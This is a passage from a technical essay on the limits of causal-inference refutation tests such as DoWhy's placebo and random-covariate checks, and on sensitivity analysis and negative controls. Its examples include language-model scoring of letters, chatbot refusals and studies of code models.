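P-values this high are weaker support than they appear, because coin tosses would produce them too. If an estimator finds nothing in noise, each placebo effect is about as likely to be above zero as below it. The share above zero then behaves like the share of heads in 100 tosses, and the formula gives a p-value of 0.92 on average. The estimator would fail only if at least 98 of the 100 reruns landed on the same side of zero, which will practically never happen by luck. This test is therefore far more lenient than an ordinary significance test at the 5% level, which wrongly rejects a true hypothesis one time in 20.

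### Why the tests give these results

Suppose that an analyst shuffles the treatment column and calls the result T′. A shuffled column is independent of the outcome, the recorded covariates Z and anything nobody recorded. Knowing T′ therefore doesn't help to predict the outcome:

E(Y | T′ = 1, Z = z) = E(Y | Z = z) = E(Y | T′ = 0, Z = z)

The two means in the adjustment formula are equal for every z, so the estimated effect tends to zero as the dataset grows. This holds however the real treatment was determined and whether Z contains all the confounders, none of them, or variables that the analyst should have left out.

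The same reasoning applies to the random common cause test. W is independent of all the other variables, so E(Y | T, Z, W) = E(Y | T, Z), and averaging over W as well as Z gives the same average treatment effect.

With regression one can also work out how much the estimate will move in a finite dataset. A result named after Ragnar Frisch, Frederick Waugh and Michael Lovell describes what it means to hold covariates fixed in a regression. First predict the treatment from the covariates and keep the errors, T̃. Then predict the outcome from the covariates and keep those errors, Ỹ. The treatment's coefficient in the full regression is the slope of Ỹ on T̃:

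β̂_T = Σ_i T̃_i Ỹ_i / Σ_i T̃_i²

Adding W to the regression removes from T̃ and Ỹ whatever W can predict. In a very large dataset W predicts nothing, so the errors stay as they were and so does the slope. In a small one W will resemble the treatment and the outcome slightly by luck, and the estimate moves by

β̂_T (without W) − β̂_T (with W) = γ̂ · δ̂

Here γ̂ is W's coefficient in the regression for the outcome, and δ̂ is the treatment's coefficient in a regression that predicts W from the treatment and the other covariates. Both are zero apart from sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Their product shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the estimate's standard error. With 100 cases, adding W typically moves the estimate by about a tenth of its standard error.

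### How a false effect passes

Go back to the 100 letters and the analyst who forgot about length and got a false effect of 0.30 for politeness.

When the analyst shuffles the politeness column, the polite and impolite groups each get about 25 of the 50 long letters. One shuffle might put 27 long letters in the polite group and 23 in the impolite group, giving a placebo effect of 0.47 − 0.43 = 0.04. Over many shuffles, the placebo effects average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.05. When the analyst instead adds a random column to the regression, the estimate stays at 0.30, give or take 0.004. An analyst who had adjusted for length would also pass both tests.

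| | Length left out | Length included |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect of politeness | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Average after shuffling politeness | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average after adding a random covariate | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Placebo treatment test | pass | pass |
| Random common cause test | pass | pass |

The other two tests are no better at telling the analyses apart. On random subsets of 80 letters, the false effect is still 0.30, give or take 0.02, and a dummy outcome of random noise has no connection with length.

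The false effect exists because long letters tend to be polite. Shuffling politeness removes this confounding from the placebo data, so passing the test only confirms that the estimator works when confounding is absent.

Many people call the random common cause test the random confounder test, and PyWhy describes the added column as a "randomly generated confounder". But W is no confounder, since it causes neither the treatment nor the outcome. The computer draws it after all the letters have arrived and the model has scored them. DoWhy adds W to the causal graph with arrows to the treatment and the outcome, but there are no such influences in the data. The formula for the change in the estimate makes the difference plain. For length, γ is 0.5 (a long letter scores 0.5 higher) and δ is 0.6 (80% of polite letters are long, against 20% of impolite ones). Their product is 0.30, the whole of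 the false effect. For a random column both numbers are about zero. Someone who reads that an estimate "survived the addition of a random confounder" may think that it would survive a real one, and the test gives no reason to believe this. (DoWhy has a separate tool that simulates a confounder linked to both variables, described in PyWhy's *Simulation-based sensitivity analysis*.)

Sharma and colleagues, who developed DoWhy, claim more for some of these tests than the derivations allow. They compare the placebo treatment and dummy outcome tests to software "integration tests", which check a whole system, rather than "unit tests", which check one part. They write that these tests can detect errors in any part of the analysis, including "incorrect identification". But with backdoor adjustment, the usual case, a shuffled treatment can't reveal incorrect identification, because its estimated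 effect tends to zero with any adjustment set.

Sharma and colleagues give an example in which a treatment raises the outcome by roughly 10 units, entirely through a third variable, m. An analyst who mistakes m for a confounder holds it fixed and estimates an effect of zero, with a narrow confidence interval. They write that the analyst cannot discover the error from the data. The wrong estimate would also pass both refutation tests, because a shuffled treatment would have an effect of about zero and adding a random covariate would leave the estimate at zero.

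Their more modest claim, that the tests check only some necessary conditions, is easier to defend. They also report that users have trouble interpreting the results. For example, if a test fails on one of several datasets from the same system, it isn't clear whether to trust the estimates from the others.

Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe (2023), in *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference*, give a general rule for how much a pass is worth. Let p₀ be the probability that a sound analysis fails the test and p₁ the probability that a flawed one fails. By Bayes' rule, a pass changes the odds that the analysis is sound as follows:

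odds after a pass = odds before · (1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁)

If 5% of sound analyses and 80% of flawed ones fail a test, passing it multiplies the odds that an analysis is sound by 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75. If both fail at the same rate, passing doesn't change the odds. This is true of DoWhy's placebo and random common cause tests when the possible flaw is a missing confounder, so passing four such tests also leaves the odds unchanged.

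According to Eggers and colleagues, a placebo treatment is useful only if it has no effect on the outcome but is open to the same confounding as the real treatment. Suppose that long letters are more likely to have a postscript, and that the model ignores postscripts. An analyst who leaves out length will find a false effect of postscripts too, which should cast doubt on the estimate for politeness. Shuffled politeness can't reveal this problem, because shuffling breaks the link between politeness and length.

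Even when an experimenter edits the inputs, both tests can pass an estimate that attributes the effect to the wrong feature. Suppose an experimenter rewrites letters to be more polite, and the rewriting makes some short letters long. The scores rise because of the added length, but the experimenter credits politeness. Shuffling the "polite" and "impolite" labels brings the estimated effect to zero, and adding a random covariate leaves it unchanged, so the estimate passes both tests.

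### What the tests can catch

The tests are better at finding faults in the estimator or the code. PyWhy describes them as "necessary conditions that any good estimation procedure should satisfy", and a procedure that reports an effect of a shuffled column is clearly broken. For example, the programmer may have typed the name of the original treatment column into a later step, so that step never uses the placebo. The placebo effect will then be 0.30 instead of zero. The test takes a minute and is well worth running, because this kind of mistake is easy to make and may not cause an error message.

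The placebo test can also expose a procedure that finds effects by searching for them. Suppose a company has ten departments with 100 letters each, and an analyst's program estimates the effect of politeness in each department and reports the largest. On shuffled data, the largest of the ten effects will average about 0.08 and will almost always be positive, so the program fails the test. The test catches the problem only if the program repeats the search in every rerun, so an analyst who searches by hand and then tests only the department with the largest effect will pass.

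With four departments, the program would report an average effect of about 0.05 from pure noise and still pass the placebo test. About 7% of its placebo effects would fall below zero, counting half of the exact ties, which gives a p-value of about 0.14. But the average of 100 reruns has a standard error of less than 0.004, so the program is clearly finding effects where there are none. The average placebo effect, which DoWhy prints, is a better check than the p-value alone.

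The random common cause test can reveal unstable matching. An analyst who matches 30 treated cases to untreated ones on 15 covariates may have few good matches, and adding a sixteenth covariate, even a meaningless one, will change which cases are paired. If the effect then varies widely between reruns, the original estimate depended on which cases happened to be matched. Weighting can be unstable for a similar reason. In a small dataset, the propensity model overfits to random columns, which pushes some scores towards 0 or 1 and inflates the weights.

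The p-value can mislead here too, because it measures whether τ̂ lies near the middle of the reruns but not how far apart they are. If τ̂ is 0.10 and the reruns scatter evenly between −0.20 and 0.40, half of them are above τ̂ and half below, so the p-value is close to 1. The spread of the reruns shows how stable the estimate is.

Rerunning an estimate can also reveal problems that didn't show up the first time. The other dataset in PyWhy's example, named after the economist Robert LaLonde, has 445 people, some of whom took part in a job-training programme. Propensity score weighting puts the programme's effect on yearly earnings at about $1,640. The first run printed no warnings, but the rerun with a random covariate printed dozens of warnings that the propensity model had stopped before converging. These are a good reason to rescale the data or allow the model more iterations, but they don't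 indicate whether a confounder is missing. Missing confounders are not a major concern in this dataset, because the 445 people come from a randomized experiment.

A rerun may reveal a problem without identifying its cause. Sharma and colleagues simulate an analyst who mistakes an instrumental variable for a confounder and adjusts for it. The estimates then vary widely from sample to sample, which resampling the data would reveal. But nothing in the data distinguishes this mistake from an estimation problem, so the analyst might collect more data or try a more sophisticated estimator when the remedy is to drop the variable from the adjustment set.

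Placebo runs of another kind can show that standard errors are too small. Eggers and colleagues describe a dispute about the 1916 US presidential election, in which Woodrow Wilson lost more support in New Jersey's beach counties than in the rest of the state. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels attributed this to a series of shark attacks and calculated a p-value of 0.01. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall then compared coastal counties with other counties in 593 combinations of state and election year without shark attacks. The difference was significant in 27% of them, when about 5% would be expected by chance. Votes in coastal counties often shift together for reasons unrelated to shark attacks, so the original p-value was too low.

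Shuffling the treatment county by county would have missed this, because it breaks up the pattern of treatment along the coast. The same problem arises in studies of language models that treat repeated answers to one prompt as independent cases. It stays visible if the treatment is shuffled across whole prompts, but not if it is shuffled across individual answers.

### Small samples and equivalence testing

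A small sample makes most placebo tests easier to pass. Suppose the analyst of the letters uses postscripts as the placebo, and half of the letters have one. With 100 letters, the standard error of the placebo effect is 0.05, so the test fails only if the effect is larger than about 0.10. With 25 letters, the standard error is 0.10, so the test passes even if the effect is 0.19. An analyst could therefore make failure less likely by discarding data.

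The mistake lies in treating "we found no significant effect" as if it meant "there is no effect". Hartman and Hidalgo (2018), in *An Equivalence Approach to Balance and Placebo Tests*, propose to reverse the burden of proof. The usual test starts from the hypothesis that the placebo effect, δ, is zero and looks for evidence against it. Their equivalence test starts from the hypothesis that the placebo effect is large enough to matter, and the researcher has to produce evidence that it is not:

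H₀: |δ| ≥ ε

H₁: |δ| < ε

The researcher chooses ε, the largest effect that would be harmless. The simplest version of the test consists of two one-sided tests, one to rule out effects above ε and the other to rule out effects below −ε. In large samples, passing both at the 5% level amounts to

|δ̂| + 1.645 · SE < ε

A small sample now makes the test harder to pass, because the standard error counts against the researcher. (Hartman and Hidalgo themselves prefer a related test that has more power in small samples.)

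They prefer that researchers choose ε from knowledge of the subject, and suggest a default of 0.36 standard deviations of the variable for those who can't. The letters' scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, so ε would be 0.09. With 100 letters, the estimated placebo effect would have to be within 0.01 of zero to pass, and with 25 letters no result could pass. The default still allows a fairly large bias, since 0.09 is almost a third of an effect of 0.30.

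Because readers may disagree about ε, Hartman and Hidalgo also recommend reporting the smallest ε for which the data would pass, so that readers can decide whether an effect of that size would matter. They call the range from −ε to ε for this smallest ε the equivalence confidence interval.

Equivalence testing also solves the opposite problem, in which a very large sample makes a negligible difference statistically significant. Henry Brady and John McNulty studied what happened to turnout when Los Angeles moved the polling places of millions of voters. Their design required that the affected voters had previously lived about as far from their polling places as everyone else. The difference was 0.034 miles, or 60 yards. With so many voters it was highly significant, so the design failed by the usual standard. Hartman and Hidalgo set ε at 0.2 standard deviations, about 98 yards, and the data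 passed easily. The equivalence confidence interval extended to 61 yards in either direction, so readers can judge whether an extra walk of that length keeps people from voting.

*A Practical Guide to Counterfactual Estimators for Causal Inference* (2021) also applies the equivalence test, with the same default of 0.36 standard deviations, to data that follow the same units over time. In its simulated example, two of the three estimators fail both the usual test and the equivalence test, and the third passes both. *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (2025) compares an observational study with a randomized trial and calls the two approaches the falsification test and the equivalence test. It notes that the equivalence test resembles the tests drug companies use to show that two medicines are interchangeable.

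Eggers and colleagues are less enthusiastic about equivalence testing. They consider it a reasonable response to a common misreading, but point out that we learn little from an imprecise placebo test whichever null hypothesis it uses. They also worry that researchers will adjust or select their placebo tests to get the insignificant results they want. Reversing the null hypothesis makes this harder, but gives researchers a new incentive to hunt for significant results.

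In either form, the test can only be as good as the placebo. Hartman and Hidalgo write that passing shows that the data are consistent with the observable consequences of a sound design, which doesn't establish that the design is sound. Passing is especially weak evidence of a sound design when the placebo is a shuffled treatment. The average of 100 placebo effects from the letters has a standard error of 0.005, so it would pass an equivalence test with ε as small as 0.02, whether or not the adjustment set includes length.

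### Turning test results into scores

*F-DACE* (Dey, 2026) describes a system that uses refutation tests to help decide whether to recommend price reductions (markdowns) to shops. It estimates each effect with a causal forest (a form of double machine learning), DoWhy's linear regression, and a regression that allows for fixed differences between shops and between weeks. It gives each estimate an overlap score and a refutation score between 0 and 1 that reflects how well the estimate held up in the tests. The lower of the two scores is the estimate's validity. The system recommends a markdown only if the estimates are precise, valid and in agreement. A refutation or overlap score below 0.20 blocks the recommendation, even if the estimate is very precise.

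Dey applied the system to sales records from 45 Walmart stores over 6,435 store-weeks, covering five types of markdown. The system made no recommendation about any of them. The tests were somewhat useful for the second type. The regression estimated that this markdown added $39,845 in sales per store per week, with a confidence interval well above zero, but the causal forest's estimate had a refutation score of 0.00 and triggered the veto.

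High scores are harder to interpret. The regression estimate for the third markdown, $48,249, scored 0.99. If the stores had run unrecorded advertising in the same weeks, the estimate would be too high, but the score could be just as good. For the fifth markdown, the fixed-effects regression produced no usable estimate, only a zero with a standard error of zero, but still scored a perfect 1.00.

The system's results on simulated data are more informative because the true effects are known. Dey ran 180 simulations, 30 in each of six conditions. The system wrongly recommended an action in 17.2% of them, compared with 33.3% for the causal forest alone and 35.6% for the linear regression alone. Most of the improvement seems to come from requiring the three estimates to agree. A much simpler rule, which is to act only when all three point the same way, gave the same decision in 179 of 180 simulations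 and a slightly better one in the other.

The system made 31 false recommendations. It made 30 of them in the 30 simulations where the action had no effect but a hidden confounder made it look beneficial, and one in the other 150 simulations. Dey calls this failure under hidden confounding the most important limit of the method, since estimators that all omit the same cause will agree whether or not they are right.

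## Sensitivity analysis and negative controls

An analyst who suspects a hidden confounder can calculate how strong it would have to be to account for the whole estimated effect. This kind of sensitivity analysis goes back to the dispute about smoking. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed that a hidden trait could explain away the link between smoking and lung cancer only if it was at least as strongly related to smoking as smoking was to the disease. *Sensitivity Analysis for Quantiles of Hidden Biases in Matched Observational Studies* (2023) summarizes the argument that smoking probably causes lung cancer if no such trait is likely to exist.

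### Simulating a confounder

The most direct method is to invent a confounder and see what it does to the estimate. PyWhy's manual describes one way to build it:

1. Predict the treatment from the recorded covariates, and the outcome from the covariates and the treatment. Keep the errors of both predictions.
2. Draw a random column centred on a weighted sum of the two errors, so that it is correlated with both.
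3. Remove from this column whatever the covariates can predict.

The analyst then adds the column to the adjustment set, estimates the effect again, and repeats the exercise with larger weights.

No simulation is necessary for the 100 letters of complaint. The analyst who left out length estimated an effect of 0.30 for politeness, and adjusting for a confounder changes this to 0.30 − γ · δ. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, call γ the confounder's impact (how much the outcome differs with it) and δ its imbalance (how much more common it is among treated cases).

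| Imbalance | Impact 0.1 | Impact 0.3 | Impact 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

Length is in the bottom right-hand corner. The random common cause test is always in the top row, where the estimate stays at 0.30 whatever the impact.

Researchers often argue only about the direction of the bias, according to *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026), but with a table like this one they have to argue about its size. Cinelli and Hazlett use the example of a survey of refugees from Darfur, in which people injured in attacks on their villages scored 0.097 higher on a scale of support for peace that runs from 0 to 1. A sceptic might reply that people in the village centre were more likely to be hurt and also had different opinions. If the injured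 were 25 percentage points more likely to live in the centre, living there would have to be associated with a score about 0.4 higher to explain the result. Cinelli and Hazlett suggest that such a large difference is hard to believe in small villages whose centres are much like their outskirts.

Unless the user chooses strengths for the simulated confounder, DoWhy's simulation tool uses a range from the weakest to the strongest of the recorded confounders. This range is a poor guide if the analyst recorded only unimportant confounders. If the company had recorded only the day its letters arrived, the default range would be close to zero, and the estimate would look very robust.

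### How much a confounder would have to explain

Impact and imbalance are easy to interpret for a yes/no confounder such as living in the centre, but not for something like political attitudes, which has no natural unit. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore measure strength by partial R², the share of the remaining variation in one variable that another explains. Let R²_T be the share of the variation in the treatment, after adjustment for the covariates, that the hidden confounder explains. Let R²_Y be the share it explains of the variation in the outcome, after adjustment for the covariates and the treatment. Then

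|bias| = SE · √df · √[ R²_Y · R²_T / (1 − R²_T) ]

SE is the estimate's standard error, and df is the regression's degrees of freedom (the number of cases minus the number of coefficients). Both appear in an ordinary regression table.

To summarize the formula in one number, Cinelli and Hazlett propose the robustness value. It is the share of both treatment and outcome that a confounder would have to explain to bring the estimate to zero, if it explained the same share of each:

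RV = ½ · [ √(f⁴ + 4f²) − f² ], where f = |t| / √df

and t is the estimate divided by its standard error. For the letters, SE · √df is 0.4, so f is 0.30 / 0.4 = 0.75 and the robustness value is 0.52. A confounder would have to explain 52% of the variation in politeness and 52% of the remaining variation in the scores.

The estimate is entirely false, even though the robustness value seems high. Length explains only 36% of the variation in politeness, but it explains all of the remaining variation in the scores, so the bias is 0.4 · √(0.36 / 0.64) = 0.30, which is the whole estimate. The robustness value rules out only confounders that explain less than that share of both the treatment and the outcome. For this reason, Cinelli and Hazlett recommend also reporting the partial R² of the treatment with the outcome. It equals the share of the treatment that a confounder would have to explain to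 reduce the estimate to zero if it explained all the remaining variation in the outcome. For the letters, it is 0.36.

A confounder that explains all the remaining variation is much less far-fetched for a language model at temperature zero than for a survey of attitudes. The model computes its output from the text alone, so the rest of the text, taken together, can account for all the variation that the treatment doesn't. The formula covers groups of confounders as well as single ones. Studies of found prompts should therefore report the second number, the more cautious of the two.

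More data would not make the estimate more robust to unobserved confounding. With 10,000 letters in the same proportions, t would rise from 7.4 to 75, but the robustness value would still be 0.52.

Judging whether a strong enough confounder exists requires knowledge of the subject matter, and *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) calls this one of the hardest parts of a sensitivity analysis. Researchers can compare the possible confounder with a covariate they have measured. In Darfur the militias singled out women for sexual violence, so a researcher could argue that no hidden trait predicted who was harmed as well as gender did. If a measured covariate explains 20% of the variation in the treatment, a separate confounder of equal strength also explains 20% of the total, which is 25% of the 80% that the covariate leaves unexplained. In *sensemakr*, a tutorial for the software, Cinelli, Ferwerda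 and Hazlett warn that analysts who reuse the covariate's own figure for the confounder can seriously underestimate the bias.

Few researchers run these checks. In three leading political science journals for 2017, Cinelli and Hazlett found 64 papers that clearly described a causal strategy other than a randomized experiment, and only four of them included a formal sensitivity analysis.

### Rosenbaum's bound

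The statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed a method for matched data. Take two matched cases, i and j, with probabilities π_i and π_j of receiving the treatment. If the matching has removed all confounding, the probabilities are equal. Rosenbaum lets the odds differ by up to a factor of Γ:

1/Γ ≤ [π_i / (1 − π_i)] / [π_j / (1 − π_j)] ≤ Γ

A Γ of 1 means there is no hidden bias. *Selection on Unobservables* explains that at a Γ of 2, one of two cases that look alike could have twice the other's odds of treatment. The analyst raises Γ until the result could be due to confounding and chance, then reports that value.

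Suppose an analyst pairs polite letters with impolite ones on the same subject. In 100 of the pairs, the model marks exactly one letter as urgent, and in 75 of those it is the polite one. If politeness has no effect, the chance that the urgent letter is the polite one can be as high as Γ / (1 + Γ). At Γ = 1 this is one half, and a split of 75 to 25 would almost never occur. At Γ = 2 it is two thirds, and 75 or more such pairs would occur about 5% of the time. The finding therefore holds against any confounder that changes the odds of politeness by less than a factor of about two.

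Letter length would easily overturn the result, because the odds that a letter is polite are 4 to 1 for long letters and 1 to 4 for short ones, an odds ratio of 16. Γ limits only the confounder's link with the treatment. The method assumes the worst case for its link with the outcome, in which the confounder predicts the outcome almost perfectly.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, uses Rosenbaum's bound in a study of how people react when a chatbot refuses a request. The treatment is the model's refusal, and the outcome is whether the user writes again after the first reply. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so they may refuse a prompt one time and answer the same prompt another time. One prompt appeared word for word ten times in the logs, and the model refused it nine times and complied once. Kireyev treats this randomness as a natural experiment, adjusting for the text of the prompt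 and a score for how risky it is. Refusals lowered the chance that the user would write again by between 3 and 17 percentage points in seven of the 13 combinations of model and user group with enough data for a precise estimate. There was no clear effect in the other six.

For six of the 13 combinations, a hidden confounder would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal (a Γ above 3) to overturn the matched result. Kireyev advises readers to treat any result with a Γ below 1.5 as suggestive at best. The paper also reports the number of refusals, the overlap and four different estimates for each combination, and these help readers see that two of the six high values are misleading. For Koala-13b, matching on the risk score alone gives a drop of 16 points and a Γ of 3.13. But prompts with similar risk scores may have nothing else in common. In another model's data, this kind of matching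 paired a request for code to destroy the world with an exam question about a facial nerve. Adjusting for the text as well reduces Koala's drop to 3.1 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

### Negative controls

Sensitivity analysis shows how strong a confounder would have to be to explain away an effect, but it provides no evidence that one exists. A negative control can provide some. The researcher repeats the analysis with a substitute for the treatment or the outcome, chosen so that there is no causal effect to find. If an effect still appears, something other than causation produced it. For the letters, postscripts could serve as a negative-control treatment, because the model ignores them but they are linked to length, as politeness is. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), following the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and colleagues,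 also describes negative-control outcomes, which the treatment cannot affect but which are thought to have the same confounders as the real outcome.

Eggers and colleagues describe a negative-control treatment from Leonid Peisakhin and Arturas Rozenas's study of Russian television in Ukraine. Districts with better reception of Russian news voted more heavily for pro-Russian parties, but perhaps they would have done so anyway. Peisakhin and Rozenas therefore looked at reception of Russian sports channels, which carry no political news. Sports reception should depend on much the same geography as news reception, but districts where it was better did not vote more heavily for pro-Russian parties.

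A shuffled treatment is not a true negative control, because it shares no confounding with any other variable. PyWhy still labels the placebo and random common cause tests "negative control", so an estimate reported as passing negative controls may have passed either true negative controls or these tests.

Suppose a company's chatbot answers 78% of polite questions correctly and 66% of the others. The company suspects that careful writers are both politer and clearer. It could use its old keyword search as a negative control, because the search discards words such as "please" and "thank you" before looking for a help page, so clarity can affect the results but politeness can't. In a test with 500 questions of each kind, the search finds the right page for 61% of the polite questions and 51% of the others. The standard error of this gap is about 3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.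 The polite questions must differ from the rest in some way that helps the search, and the same difference may well help the chatbot.

Subtracting the search's 10 points from the chatbot's 12 gives the effect of politeness, 2 points, only if clear writing helped both systems equally, and a language model can probably handle a muddled question better than a keyword search can. Bots and colleagues describe several methods for correcting an estimate in this way, all of which need additional assumptions beyond those for detecting a bias.

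Detecting bias with a negative control can also go wrong. *Negative controls* points out that an effect on the control may come from measurement error or missing data, and that a result near zero may hide biases that cancel each other out. For example, if careful writers also wrote longer questions, and the extra words made the keyword search less accurate, the gap could vanish even though clarity still helped the chatbot.

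A different approach, from Martijn Schuemie and colleagues, uses many negative controls at once. Their original study had two applications, one with 37 treatments known to be harmless and the other with 67. The spread of the estimated effects for these treatments shows how far from zero the estimates tend to be when there is no true effect, and the researcher compares the real estimate with that spread instead of with zero. Someone with a large log of prompts could do the same with dozens of features that ought not to matter, although it may be hard to be sure a language model ignores them.

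### Benchmarks with a known effect

We can measure how often a check catches bias by trying it on data for which the true effect is known. *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (Bynum and Cho, 2024) produces such data with a language model. The user draws a causal graph and lists the phrases that each variable can take. The model then fills in the variables one by one, given only the text of each variable's direct causes. The user can set the treatment to either value and rerun the later steps, which gives both potential outcomes for every case.

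Bynum and Cho's main example has 14 variables describing a breast cancer patient, with the tumour's level of the protein PD-L1 as the treatment and the choice of therapy as the outcome. They generated 1,000 datasets with each of two models and tested a range of estimators. On the data from GPT-2, a small early model, the best estimator had a typical error of 0.0003 when it could use every covariate. When they hid four covariates, including age and menopausal status, the error rose to 0.0095. Comparing treated and untreated cases without any adjustment gave an error of 0.0172, so hiding the four covariates undid more than half of the benefit of adjustment.

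These results concern estimators, but the same data could be used to evaluate refutation tests. One would run each test on analyses with all the covariates and on analyses missing four of them, then count the failures. The two failure rates are p₀ and p₁ in Eggers and colleagues' formula for how much evidence a pass provides. A good negative control should fail much more often when covariates are missing.

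Dey's simulations of shop markdowns come close to such a measurement, and in them the system failed every time there was hidden confounding. But they tested a whole system under one kind of confounding, and individual tests could have different failure rates.

These methods all address confounding, which is the main worry when prompts come from a log. They are much less useful when an experimenter makes both versions of every letter, because every hidden trait of the original is then balanced between the two groups, unless the experimenter later discards some of the pairs. If the added courtesies also make the letters longer, even a very large robustness value would not be evidence that politeness rather than length caused the effect. A comparison with another edit, such as a paraphrase, is better suited to that problem.

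## Two studies that applied the tests to language models of code

Researchers at William & Mary have applied the whole procedure, from causal graph to refutation tests, to models that write code. Palacio and colleagues first posted their method, do_code, in February 2023. In 2026, members of the same group extended it into CausalSE, a framework for software research in general. Both papers report the test results next to the estimates, so readers can compare the results with the researchers' conclusions.

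### The do_code experiments

Palacio and colleagues trained most of their models themselves on Java code from GitHub. These included a six-layer version of GPT-2 and recurrent networks (an RNN and a GRU), an older design that reads code one token at a time. All of these models are now obsolete, and they predicted code poorly. The GPT-2 model gave the correct token a median normalized probability of only 0.09, even for the kind of token it predicted best.

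The study had seven treatments. Five concerned the input, which consisted of methods (named blocks of code): whether the code had a bug (64,722 methods), whether it had comments (6,664), small differences between two near-copies of a method (666), larger differences between near-copies (8,097), and which tokens the researchers hid from the model (8,299). The other two were the number of layers in the model and the number of units in each layer.

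The main outcome was cross-entropy, which measures how badly a model predicts the tokens of a program, so lower is better. As possible confounders, the researchers measured properties of the code such as its length and its numbers of loops, variables and nested blocks. They used propensity matching for yes/no treatments and linear regression for numerical ones. Then they ran four tests: the placebo treatment, the random common cause, a random subset of the data, and a simulated confounder correlated with both the treatment and the outcome. For three of the treatments, the GPT-2 model gave these results:

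| | Bugs | Comments | Small differences between near-copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect on cross-entropy | −0.0002 | 0.0026 | 0.56 |
| With a random covariate | −0.0002 | 0.0015 | 0.57 |
| With a simulated confounder | −0.0001 | 0.0007 | 0.27 |
| With a placebo treatment | 0.0001 | 0.0006 | not run |
| On random subsets | −0.0002 | 0.0016 | not run |

### Buggy code

Before estimating the effect of bugs, the researchers compared the cross-entropy of buggy and repaired code using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For GPT-2 the distance was 0.67, but the average treatment effect was only −0.0002. They concluded that bugs do not affect the model's predictions and that a confounder, probably the code's length, had produced the association.

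The conclusion about bugs may well be right, but the argument for confounding is weak. The distance measures how little two distributions overlap, whereas the ATE is a difference between two means in units of cross-entropy, so one can be large and the other tiny without any confounding. Showing that adjustment removed a bias would require comparing the ATE with the unadjusted difference in means.

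The 0.67 may also overstate the difference between the two groups. Palacio and colleagues illustrate the distance with bootstrapped values of cross-entropy. Bootstrapping usually means drawing many random resamples of the data and averaging each one. With thousands of methods, these averages cluster so tightly that two groups with almost the same mean may have little overlap. If the researchers calculated the 0.67 this way, the two means differed by only about twice the standard error of one mean, which would not be statistically significant.

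Length does not look like a strong confounder here either. The bias from a confounder depends on its impact and its imbalance. Length has a large impact (its correlation with GPT-2's cross-entropy is 0.88), but its imbalance is small because every buggy method has a repaired counterpart of roughly the same length. On the same scale from 0 to 1, the distance between the lengths of buggy and repaired code is 0.06.

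The estimate passed all four tests, but an estimate this close to zero passes them easily. If a programming error had made the software ignore the treatment column, the estimates would also have been close to zero in every row of the table. The placebo effect is half the size of the real one, so both could easily be noise. The results do support the conclusion that bugs made little difference to cross-entropy averaged over a whole method. However, a repair may change only a few tokens, so the average could hide a large effect on the tokens next to the bug.

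The experiment on layers has a similar problem. For GPT-2, the number of layers had a correlation of 0.725 with the probability that the model assigned to the correct token when that token was a bracket, semicolon or other mark of a code block. The ATE, estimated by linear regression, was 0.018 for each additional layer. The models had 6, 12 and 24 layers, so this estimate implies that going from 6 layers to 24 raises the probability by about 0.32, a large increase. The researchers nevertheless took "extremely low" effects like this one as a sign of confounding. Confounding is also hard to imagine here, because the researchers chose the number of layers themselves, and the size of a Java method in the test data cannot have influenced their choice. Adding a random covariate left the estimate at 0.018, as it should have, but that test does not show whether 0.018 is small.

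### Comments and near-copies

The researchers rejected their result for comments. Adding a random covariate reduced GPT-2's estimate from 0.0026 to 0.0015, and re-estimating on subsets of the data gave 0.0016. The RNN's estimate fell from 0.0023 to 0.0011, and the GRU's changed sign. The researchers were right to reject these estimates, and the tests were useful for detecting that they were unstable.

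The researchers' explanation is less convincing. They mention a shortage of data as one possibility, but conclude that the failure "suggests that other hidden confounders are influencing the estimation". An independent random column carries no information about hidden confounders, so if adding one changes an estimate, the most likely cause is the estimator. The reruns support this, because GPT-2's results with a random covariate and on subsets agree with each other (0.0015 and 0.0016), as do the RNN's (0.0011 and 0.0012), and only the original estimates differ. The original matching probably paired the methods in an unrepresentative way by chance.

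The near-copies in the last column of the table are Type II clones, pieces of code that are identical except for names, literal values, types, layout and comments. Neither copy in a pair was naturally the treated one, so the researchers used the number of edits needed to turn one into the other as the treatment, and the difference in cross-entropy as the outcome. They used the backdoor criterion to estimate effects of 0.63 for the RNN, 0.87 for the GRU and 0.56 for GPT-2, and concluded that these small differences in the code affect the models' predictions.

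The researchers had too little data to run the placebo or subset tests. Adding a random covariate barely changed the estimates, and adding a simulated confounder cut all three by about half. The researchers described both results as stable and said that this reinforced their confidence. A simulated confounder's effect on an estimate depends on how strong the analyst makes it, so a fall by half does not by itself invalidate the estimates. But "stable" is an odd description, because the researchers had written that the estimate "should not be altered drastically" and had counted a similar result against the estimate for comments.

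They also estimated the effect of the same edits using the number of tokens as an instrumental variable, which gave effects of 0.0008, 0.0018 and 0.0017. For GPT-2, this is about 330 times smaller than the backdoor estimate, yet adding a random covariate changed neither estimate. The number of tokens is a doubtful instrument. An instrument may affect the outcome only through the treatment, but in the experiment on bugs the researchers treated the number of tokens as a confounder because it affects cross-entropy directly. If it does so for buggy code, it probably does so for near-copies too.

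For Type III clones, which differ more, the backdoor estimates were −0.10 for the RNN, 0.11 for the GRU and −0.27 for GPT-2. All three changed little when the researchers added a random covariate. The researchers sensibly concluded from the disagreement between the models that there was no consistent effect.

### Hiding parts of the code

The masking experiment used CodeBERT, a model trained to fill in hidden tokens. The researchers hid all the tokens of one syntactic type in a Python method, such as its strings or its `if` statements, and had the model fill them in. As a control, they hid a comparable number of randomly chosen tokens in the same method. They then scored how closely the completed code's structure resembled the original's, from 0 to 1.

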